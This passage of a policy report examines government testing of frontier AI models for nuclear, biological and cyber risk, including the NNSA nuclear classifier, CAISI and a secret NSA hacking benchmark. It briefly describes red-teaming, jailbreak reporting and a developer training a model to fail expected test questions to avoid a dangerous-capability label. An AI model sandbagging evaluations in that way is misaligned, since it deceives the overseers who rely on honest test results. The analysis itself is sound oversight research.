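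These figures don't measure whether Claude can help someone build a nuclear weapon, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much the model it guards knows. NNSA's red-teaming is relevant to that question, but its results remain secret.

### What outsiders cannot check

In WIRED's 2025 reporting on the partnership, critics objected mainly that outsiders have no way to check the results and that the basic science of nuclear weapons is decades old and public.

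The first objection is correct about the red-teaming. No independent scientist can repeat the tests, see the questions or find out what would have counted as a failure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar complaint about a different, unreleased Anthropic model. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she says that withholding the model stops experts from validating the company's claims, and that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates. Anthropic did give a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but nobody outside the partnership can examine the prompts it is based on.

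NNSA is also not fully independent of Anthropic. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in July 2025, the month before the classifier announcement, NNSA's Livermore laboratory extended access to Claude to about 10,000 staff, whose research includes nuclear deterrence. Anthropic credits NNSA and the national laboratories with helping to develop the classifier, but doesn't name the laboratories. There is no evidence that the contract influenced any test, but the public has to trust an evaluator whose laboratory is a large customer of the company being evaluated.

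NNSA and Anthropic justify the arrangement on the grounds that the government has expertise nobody else has. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that the agency was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy work, said the government had expertise that developers needed to test for certain risks. Anthropic said at the time that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. By February 2026 it said that it did not publish the results. It may have shared some findings privately, but that would not help the public judge them.

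This defence justifies having NNSA do the testing and keeping some details secret, but not withholding every result from the public. NNSA could state whether a model had crossed a broad threshold of concern, as Anthropic does for biology. A hostile government might learn even from that which models were worth using, but neither organisation has made that argument in its public accounts.

The second objection is that the science is public. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear physics alone. Someone with internet access can already read about fission, so a model that explains it adds little, and no chatbot can supply the plutonium or enriched uranium. On this view, a classifier that flagged basic physics would mostly affect students.

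The public literature on nuclear weapons contains mistakes, guesses and contradictions, and the government doesn't mark which accounts are right. A model that reliably picked out the correct ones could help a weapons programme even if everything it said was already in print. Only people who know the secret answers could recognise that this had happened, which is the best argument for testing with cleared specialists. That argument holds even if the model has never seen classified material. It is not publicly known whether any Claude model has shown this ability.

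Bringing commercial AI and weapons laboratories closer together also creates security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers research partnerships in general rather than NNSA's tests. It argues that they give hackers more ways in, because the unclassified computing around the closed nuclear networks is less well protected. A spy who only wanted to steal an AI model might also appear to be probing nuclear systems, and the United States might respond more severely as a result. An agency that tests unreleased models has to protect the developer's secrets as well as its own.

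### Where the partnership stood in 2026

The Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, describes the NNSA partnership as continuing. Soon afterwards, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported in March that his announcement gave agencies six months to comply. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* quoted retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan as saying that Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings.

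NNSA is part of a federal department, so an order to all agencies would seem to apply to it. Officials could have treated testing a product for danger differently from using it for office work or research, but the public record does not show whether they did.

Anthropic's later system cards don't settle it either. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against two weapons thresholds, both covering only chemical and biological weapons. The Opus 4.6 card two months earlier used thresholds for all CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has sections on chemical and biological risk but none on nuclear risk.

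There are at least three possible explanations. The testing may have stopped, it may have continued without Anthropic mentioning it, or Anthropic may have dropped the nuclear section because its revised thresholds no longer called for one. The change in thresholds makes the third explanation plausible, but even if it is correct, it leaves open whether NNSA was still testing. February 2026 is the last date for which Anthropic clearly confirmed the partnership, so anyone who cites it as a working model after that is assuming it continued.

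This uncertainty also matters because Anthropic relies on NNSA for all its nuclear testing. If the government stopped testing, the company would still have its classifier and indicator list, but no published method for finding out whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. If government testing in biology stopped, Anthropic would lose a source of expert judgement but could still run its own tests.

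### What would carry over to biology

A government could copy several parts of the nuclear arrangement for biology with little change, because they don't depend on physics. It could put a model on a secure system, let cleared specialists question it, and report broad scores to the developer. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has already done something similar with other US agencies. It spent one week red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6 on biology, looking at whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and workable ideas to experts "in a national security context". Anthropic described the exercise without giving results or saying whether it used classified information. The exercise was also much shorter than the year NNSA spent before it started work on the classifier.

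The controlled list of indicators could also be used in biological testing, and it may be the most useful part for governments that want to share a judgement but not the classified information behind it. A biodefence laboratory could tell a developer that a certain combination of questions deserves attention without explaining how it knows. The developer would not need engineers with security clearances, but it would need to keep the list confidential.

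Writing such a list would probably be harder in biology. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and relatively few people have an innocent reason to discuss the details of weapon design. Biology is a huge profession, and vaccine researchers may ask many of the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic already deals with this overlap by running real-time classifiers on biological topics and relaxing them for researchers who pass its Life Sciences Verification Program. Secret knowledge might help it separate dangerous questions from harmless ones more accurately, but some questions would be equally useful to researchers and attackers.

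The agency that writes the list of indicators also needs the authority to release it. NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, which administers Restricted Data. It oversees the laboratories that understand the information and leads the testing, so it can weigh an indicator's value against the damage from disclosing it largely within one organisation. The department's *AI*, a public summary of its national security work, gives the department the lead on nuclear and radiological testing of AI models through NNSA. For chemical and biological threats, the department only "coordinates across the U.S. government". Biological secrets have many owners, including allied governments. Each owner could remove the indicators it considered too revealing, and the developer might receive a list that was safe to share but too vague to use.

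The lack of a biological equivalent to Restricted Data also has advantages. Developers, universities and contractors can write their own biological tests from published science, and other scientists can criticise those tests. If a secret government test gave different results from the open ones, the developer would at least know that something was missing. NNSA's nuclear tests have no comparable public check.

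A mistake would also matter more in biology. When a nuclear classifier misses a dangerous conversation, the user still has to obtain material that governments guard closely. Many biological materials and much of the equipment have ordinary uses and are easier to get. A classifier that missed 5% of dangerous conversations might be acceptable as one of several barriers to a nuclear weapon. In biology, the same miss rate would make prevention depend more on other safeguards and on the difficulty of the laboratory work.

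## The US plan for classified biological tests, and what replaced it

Six months after NNSA began testing Claude, President Biden told federal agencies to work towards classified tests of whether AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. He gave these agencies fewer tasks and more time than those responsible for nuclear and cyber risk. He left office before any of the deadlines arrived, and President Trump cancelled the plan in June 2026. By then CAISI had signed agreements with AI developers that allow tests in classified environments, but the agreements don't show that anyone has run a biological test in one.

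### What Biden ordered in 2024

Biden's instructions are in section 3.3 of the White House memorandum of 24 October 2024, usually called NSM-25. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models before their release, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and what models might do when acting on their own. If companies cooperated, CAISI had 180 days to start testing at least two leading models. It also had to issue guidance within that period on how developers could measure whether a model might help someone develop a biological weapon.

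Other agencies would handle the classified work. The table gives their main deadlines, with calendar dates counted from the day of the memorandum.

| Risk | Responsible agencies | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop the ability to run fast, systematic classified tests | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop a similar ability, for classified and unclassified tests | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
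| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI, consulting the Defense Department | Write a roadmap for future classified tests | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project with facilities capable of classified tests | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

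Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so all of this work fell due under Trump.

The nuclear instructions were much more detailed than the biological ones. NNSA had to set up systems that could run tests using Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats. It also needed automated tests, a way for experts to question models directly, and the technical and legal means to bring in a company's model quickly. Once it had a model, it had 30 days to finish an initial evaluation. Where appropriate, this would include testing a version of the model given extra training to bring out more of its abilities. The Energy Department had to report to the president at least once a year.

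No agency had to run a classified biological test of a model by a set date. The duty to "advance" such tests fell on "the United States Government" as a whole. Even if officials had met every deadline they did have, by late July 2025 they might have had only a plan and a place to carry it out.

The roadmap had to cover the scope, scale and priority of the tests, the protection of secret information, and ways to keep the testing going. It also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. Homeland Security would supply information about threats, judge whether proposed tests were feasible, and help interpret the results.

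The plan could also have helped show whether classified knowledge makes biological tests better. Agencies had to give CAISI the results of their safety tests within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. CAISI could have compared a classified biological test with its own unclassified test of the same model. Similar results across several models would have suggested that classified knowledge added little. If the classified tests kept finding dangers that the unclassified ones missed, officials would have had a strong reason to pay for more classified tests.

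The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the memorandum's biosecurity tasks besides testing, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and voluntary standards for publishing biological AI models. These measures could have reduced the danger regardless of the test results.

### Why biology was behind

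Biden's memorandum gives no reason for the slower biological schedule, but the agencies were not equally prepared. NNSA had been testing Claude on a top secret system since April, so its new task was partly an expansion of that work. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had an AI Security Center. It could also test a model's hacking ability fairly directly by giving the model a practice network to attack. Biological testers have to use substitute tasks, and someone must first decide which ones are informative.

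No single agency was in charge of the biological work either. The Department of Energy had only a coordinating role, according to its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The roadmap needed agreement from three organisations and advice from a fourth. Agreeing on a shared programme would take longer than telling NNSA to extend its own.

The requirement to prevent misunderstanding applied only to chemical and biological tests. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons and conducts cyber operations, but it has promised under the Biological Weapons Convention never to develop biological weapons. A leaked set of biological tasks might therefore suggest that the country had a forbidden weapons programme. Leaked test questions from NNSA might give away nuclear secrets, but they wouldn't suggest that such a programme existed.

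This problem is more serious for some tests than for others. Officials could defend a list of questions for a chatbot fairly easily, because they could show that it measured a commercial product. A classified wet-lab study would be harder to defend, especially if it reproduced a realistic step in making a weapon. The secret biodefence projects that reporters revealed in 2001 caused suspicion for much the same reason.

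The public memorandum doesn't specify the roadmap's safeguards. Officials could use harmless materials and have lawyers check each study against the Convention before it starts. They could also announce that the programme exists while keeping its questions secret, as NNSA and Anthropic have done for nuclear tests. A foreign government that later learned some of the details would then have less reason for alarm, though this would not satisfy a determined critic.

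Concern about appearances probably explains only part of the delay. Officials still had to settle basic questions like how many tests to run and which to run first. Homeland Security also had to judge whether the proposed tests were feasible, which suggests that officials weren't sure all of them could be done.

The slower schedule may also have been reasonable. Most of the relevant biology is public, so CAISI's unclassified tests, which had an earlier deadline, could cover much of the risk. An unclassified nuclear test has to leave out far more than a biological one. However, officials could not know how much the unclassified biological tests were missing until they had tried at least a few classified ones.

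### Whether officials finished the roadmap and the pilot

It is unclear whether officials completed the roadmap or the pilot. They had to share the roadmap with the president's national security adviser but didn't have to publish it, so they could have finished it without outsiders knowing. The pilot would have involved more people, including staff at any company that supplied a model, but it could also have stayed secret.

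Some indirect evidence suggests that the government had not settled who would do the work. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, wrote in its June 2026 overview *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that CAISI's future was uncertain in mid-2025, around the time both tasks were due. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, suggested then that the Energy Department, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies could evaluate CBRN risks. A year later, Horizon still called the three nuclear weapons laboratories "possible homes" for classified evaluations.

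If a biological pilot had been running at one of those laboratories since July 2025, people who followed the subject closely would probably have described it more definitely, though they might not have known about it. Officials could also have written the roadmap and gone no further. Only the government can settle this, for example by telling Congress whether it finished each task. It could do so without revealing what the tests contained.

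### What replaced the plan

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. Its public text sets no task for testing biological risk. It doesn't mention chemical or nuclear risk either, so the instructions on those subjects were lost too. Trump did not address his memorandum to the departments of Commerce or Health, which were among the recipients of Biden's.

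Trump's new memorandum was instead meant to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Most of the testing it covers concerns whether their own systems are reliable and controllable. For example, it gave the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Officials also had to plan an "AI test range". An agency might be able to use the range for biological tests, but the public text doesn't require it to.

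The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* justified the change by describing Biden's memorandum as outdated and saying it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces too dependent on single suppliers. It did not explain why the administration had dropped the biological tasks.

Rescinding the memorandum did not ban classified biological tests. Agencies kept the powers Congress had given them, and the Energy Department can probably still test a model if the developer agrees. But the instruction for the roadmap was cancelled, and no public order now sets a deadline, gives Homeland Security a role or requires agencies to share their results with CAISI.

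The biological work might have continued under secret instructions. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex might cover biological testing, but the public text doesn't list its subjects. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, so the public may never have seen the whole earlier plan.

Another possible explanation is that officials were concentrating on hacking. The cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had alarmed them that spring, and a separate executive order in June set up a classified benchmark for cyber risk alone. Horizon attributes the choice of lead agencies to this focus. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects advances in biology to cause a similar shock soon, although many others are sceptical. If he is right, officials could quickly make biological testing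 a priority, but they would still need time to choose tasks, get security clearances for staff and prepare a secure facility.

Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products left open whether they could still test its models. A clause in NSPM-11 may help answer this. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore argue for continuing to test a company's models after it had stopped using them for other work. The clause doesn't show whether any agency has done this with Anthropic.

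### The taskforce and the national laboratories

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that specialises in measurement, so it needs help from other parts of government to understand weapons. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to get that help. The first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

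The taskforce's members agreed to lend CAISI their specialists and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The taskforce covers chemical and biological security, among other subjects. In principle, CAISI has access to the departments that run the main American biodefence centres.

It's less clear whether the right people within those departments take part. NIST names two Defense offices, the NSA and the office that promotes the use of AI and data. The Homeland Security office it names protects computer systems and infrastructure. None of these three offices specialises in biological weapons. The National Institutes of Health has great biological expertise, but its research is mostly civilian and open. NIST does not name the ten laboratories, so we can't tell from the list which of their biologists CAISI could call on.

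The taskforce included every agency that Biden had made responsible for the biological roadmap, and the Defense Department, which those agencies had to consult. Its announcement doesn't mention the roadmap or the pilot, though the taskforce would have been a natural place to write the roadmap. NIST last updated the announcement page on 4 May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum that the taskforce was meant to help carry out.

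The government also tested models for biological risk before this taskforce had time to do much. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both sets of tests covered biology. The reports are still useful examples of two governments testing the same model and explaining their methods in public, but the scores don't help much in judging the far more capable models released in 2026.

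OpenAI also arranged biological research directly with Los Alamos, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The two announced in July 2024 that they would study whether GPT-4o, which could respond to images and speech, helped people carry out standard laboratory tasks. In 2025, Los Alamos researchers published a similar pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which compared novices who had an AI model with novices who had only the internet.

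That study was open research, although it took place at a weapons laboratory. Los Alamos has staff with clearances and buildings approved for secret work, but its scientists also do much ordinary biology. A weapons laboratory's involvement therefore does not by itself show that a test was classified.

### What the May 2026 agreements allow

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also "support testing in classified environments".

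An unreleased model is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and the company has to agree before the government can copy it onto a system that the company's own staff may not be allowed to access. With the terms in this clause already in place, CAISI could arrange a classified test faster. But the announcement doesn't mention biology, and several other things would have to happen before secret knowledge about biological weapons affected a test.

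| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers allow tests in classified environments | NIST announced this in May 2026 |
| An agency tests a commercial model in one | NNSA did this for nuclear risk from 2024 |
| A test there covers biology | Not shown by the agreements |
| The testers use secret knowledge about biological weapons | Not shown by the agreements |
| The results change a model's safeguards or release | Not shown by the agreements |

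The closest known example of a classified test is CAISI's one-week biological exercise with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's description fits either a classified test or an ordinary test with a government audience.

A biological test run on a classified system might use only public knowledge. The testers might choose that system to protect an unreleased model, or because they plan to test the model's hacking skills there too. Conversely, secret knowledge could improve a test whose questions and answers are all public. A cleared specialist could look at a list of unclassified questions and recommend spending more time on some of them, without explaining why. The taskforce could give this kind of advice, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

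CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Some of its work has been on foreign models, such as DeepSeek V4. NIST doesn't break the total down by subject, so it could include many biological tests or only a few. It's also unclear from the total how thorough each evaluation was, because one could be a quick benchmark or several weeks of questioning by experts.

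### CAISI's money, staff and leadership

CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If CAISI spent its entire budget on 20 evaluations a year, it would have $500,000 for each and nothing left for research or guidance.

That could pay for a lot of benchmark questions and expert red-teaming, but large wet-lab studies are much more expensive. A trial with 100 people using AI and 100 using only the internet, each working four hours a day, five days a week for eight weeks, would take 32,000 hours. Paying participants an assumed $25 an hour would cost $800,000, excluding the laboratory, supplies and supervisors. Other agencies in the taskforce could cover some of these costs, but without their help CAISI could not afford to repeat such a trial for every important model.

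CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the administration hired one and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with developers in May and resigned in July after three months, according to *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a report by Taiwan's TechNews that cites Reuters. In November the head of NIST was still acting director.

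Other staff have left too. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an October podcast, the biologist Steph Guerra says that in her last government job, at NIST, she built up the federal government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. She now works on biosecurity at RAND, a research organisation. A small office loses a lot when someone who understands both biology and the security agencies leaves, even if people outside government can still advise it. But one departure doesn't show that CAISI lacks biologists.

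Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported that the centre gained more money or legal power when it changed its name to CAISSI in the autumn. A change in who supervises the staff may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The report cited an unnamed White House official. It also cited an unnamed Commerce official, who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

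In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account is consistent with the plan to move three people, but it describes an informal arrangement that may cover more of the centre. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the arrangement.

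Closer ties to the White House could help with classified biological testing, because several departments hold the knowledge and a president's staff can press them to cooperate in a way that a small Commerce office cannot. The White House official quoted by The Information cited poor coordination with Commerce as a reason for the move. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

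Critics worry that political officials could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Such interference would be especially hard to detect in biology, where parts of a report may legitimately have to stay secret. If the centre found that an important American model was dangerous and officials withheld the finding, outsiders might not know whether the officials were protecting the public or the company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued that the administration was already treating model safety as a security matter that called for secrecy. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, which leaves fewer open results for comparison.

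### The risk report commissioned in October 2026

Biosecurity returned to the White House's public plans in October. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up by Trump and led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, held its first official meeting on 15 October. It agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. One of the report's three areas will be "biosecurity and dual-use applications", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

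The task force also has to write its own report on the risks of AI and the government's responsibilities. It has 120 days to do so, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. If the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter at the October meeting, the report is due on 12 February 2027.

Neither report is a test of a model. The advisory council could review existing evidence without asking anyone to produce more. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, co-chairs the council, and its members include the technology investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The council will need help from specialists to judge biological risk in detail, and its members and advisers will need clearances to use secret evidence.

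The task force may be better placed to get that evidence, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes a White House list of those the task force will consult, which includes AI developers, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and law enforcement. The list doesn't mention biodefence laboratories, though officials could consult them privately.

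The task force also plans a system for developers to warn the government about security breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. For biology, these warnings could provide evidence of what people are trying to do with models already in use, which tests cannot. If someone bypassed a model's biological safeguards, officials would still have to work out how much its answers could help that person. They would need either results from a test they had already run on that model without its safeguards or the means to run one quickly. The White House account does not assign that work to CAISI, the Energy Department or anyone else.

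## What the secret US cyber benchmark of 2026 shows about classified testing

In 2026 the US government set up a secret benchmark for commercial AI models and a process for reviewing the most capable ones before release. The benchmark measures how well a model can hack computers. It doesn't cover biology, but it is a useful guide to how a classified biological test might work, because private companies submit unreleased models for testing against a secret standard and outsiders have to decide how far to trust the result. Much of the knowledge about hacking is public, as it is in biology. Officials chose to keep the benchmark secret without a law like the one that automatically makes nuclear weapons information secret.

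### What the order set up

President Trump ordered the benchmark on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and White House officials.

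The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The final order rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

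Giving the government access to a model is voluntary, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a company can't decline the label or contest the secret benchmark behind it. The company may not learn its result, because the order tells agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate".

Companies had other reasons to cooperate. While officials were writing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy thinks developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that by 10 July the government had approved the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release. A government might likewise get models for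 secret biological tests without a law requiring companies to take part.

### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Three days later, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement.

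Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models that present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were reportedly asked to submit models nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them.

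The threshold in the order covers only hacking, and officials have not publicly said that they extended it. The secret framework might still reach further than the order, because a "national-security risk" could include help with biological weapons.

The White House told developers in August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one.

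In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new model GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part. Altman's statement is good evidence that a review happened, but it doesn't show whether Astra crossed the threshold, whether OpenAI changed anything in response, or whether the reviewers asked about biology.

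As of early December 2026, the White House was not known to have published the framework or extended the benchmark to biology. A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does mention biology. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas in which they promised to monitor their models. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because these are the companies' own controls, an auditor could confirm that a company ran its biological tests without knowing whether they were the right tests.

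### The halt to CAISI's public assessments

The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was still testing models internally. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the officials involved included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of new agreements with developers.

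Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. The Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

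The centre can still help to produce public tests and advice, but the public no longer gets its judgements of particular models. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it and that the best answered about 67% correctly. The centre also issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

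The order is about hacking, but the reported instruction covered CAISI's model assessments in general, so a biological assessment based entirely on published science would presumably stay private too. If so, secrecy adopted for hacking risks has reduced the public evidence about biological risks.

### Why keep a test secret?

One reason to keep a test secret is that developers' models can learn the answers to a published one. Suppose a model has the skill to answer half of a 200-question test, but memorised the answers to 80 of the questions during training. It will get those 80 right and about 60 of the other 120, for a score of 70%, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted to avoid the government's label could instead train its model to fail on the questions it expected.

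Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, cited memorisation as a reason for governments to have their own tests. But Scale dealt with the problem by withholding DualChem's data, without classifying anything. NIST also runs a testbed with data withheld from developers. Memorisation is therefore no reason to classify the questions or hide the rest of the process.

A stronger reason for classification is that a test's contents can help attackers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes most of the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the NSA built a task around an unpatched software flaw, publishing the task could help people exploit the flaw.

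Secret access also lets a government test a model on the systems it most wants to protect. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, apparently separate from the order's benchmark. An unnamed official said that Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours. No outside laboratory could have run this test, and publishing its details would have shown attackers where to look.

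Public accounts of those tests also differed. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the NSA's director, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The unnamed official said that finding a vulnerability within hours did not mean the model could exploit it that quickly. The two accounts implied very different levels of danger, and outsiders could not tell which was right because the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

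### Errors that nobody outside can catch

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. Suppose a model needs to complete 70 of 100 tasks to receive the label, and a fault in the scoring marks ten successful attempts as failures. A model that completes 75 tasks will score 65 and won't receive the label, unless the NSA finds the fault itself.

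A British test published in December shows how openness can help. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had the National Cyber Security Centre help review its security design. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI disclosed a mistake in the network's router that gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. UK AISI also listed other limits, such as the lack of human defenders. These disclosures let readers discount the result. If the NSA's benchmark contains a similar mistake, its users may be relying on a flawed result without knowing it.

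Secrecy can also hide that a test is weak. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government probably isn't concealing much, because private companies know more about AI safety and the science is still immature. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell a rigorous secret test from a poor one, so they have little reason to be reassured when a model passes.

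Other developers also lose out. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source companies fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Hickok adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify models for them. The United States could share results privately with close allies, but regulators in other countries would have to repeat the tests.

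De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold while keeping the test methods secret. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length that triggered the rules, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. Publishing the threshold would help developers plan and show Congress what the government considers dangerous, but it would not reveal a faulty task or a scoring mistake.

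### Cleared outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to catch such mistakes without publishing the test. The Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These organisations already work for the security agencies and have secure facilities and technical staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model gets the label. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

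Having the assessors check the benchmark is a good answer to the complaint that nobody checks the NSA's work. They could read the tasks, rerun the scoring and ask whether the threshold makes sense. Checking the benchmark once, and again after major changes, would also take less time than reviewing every model.

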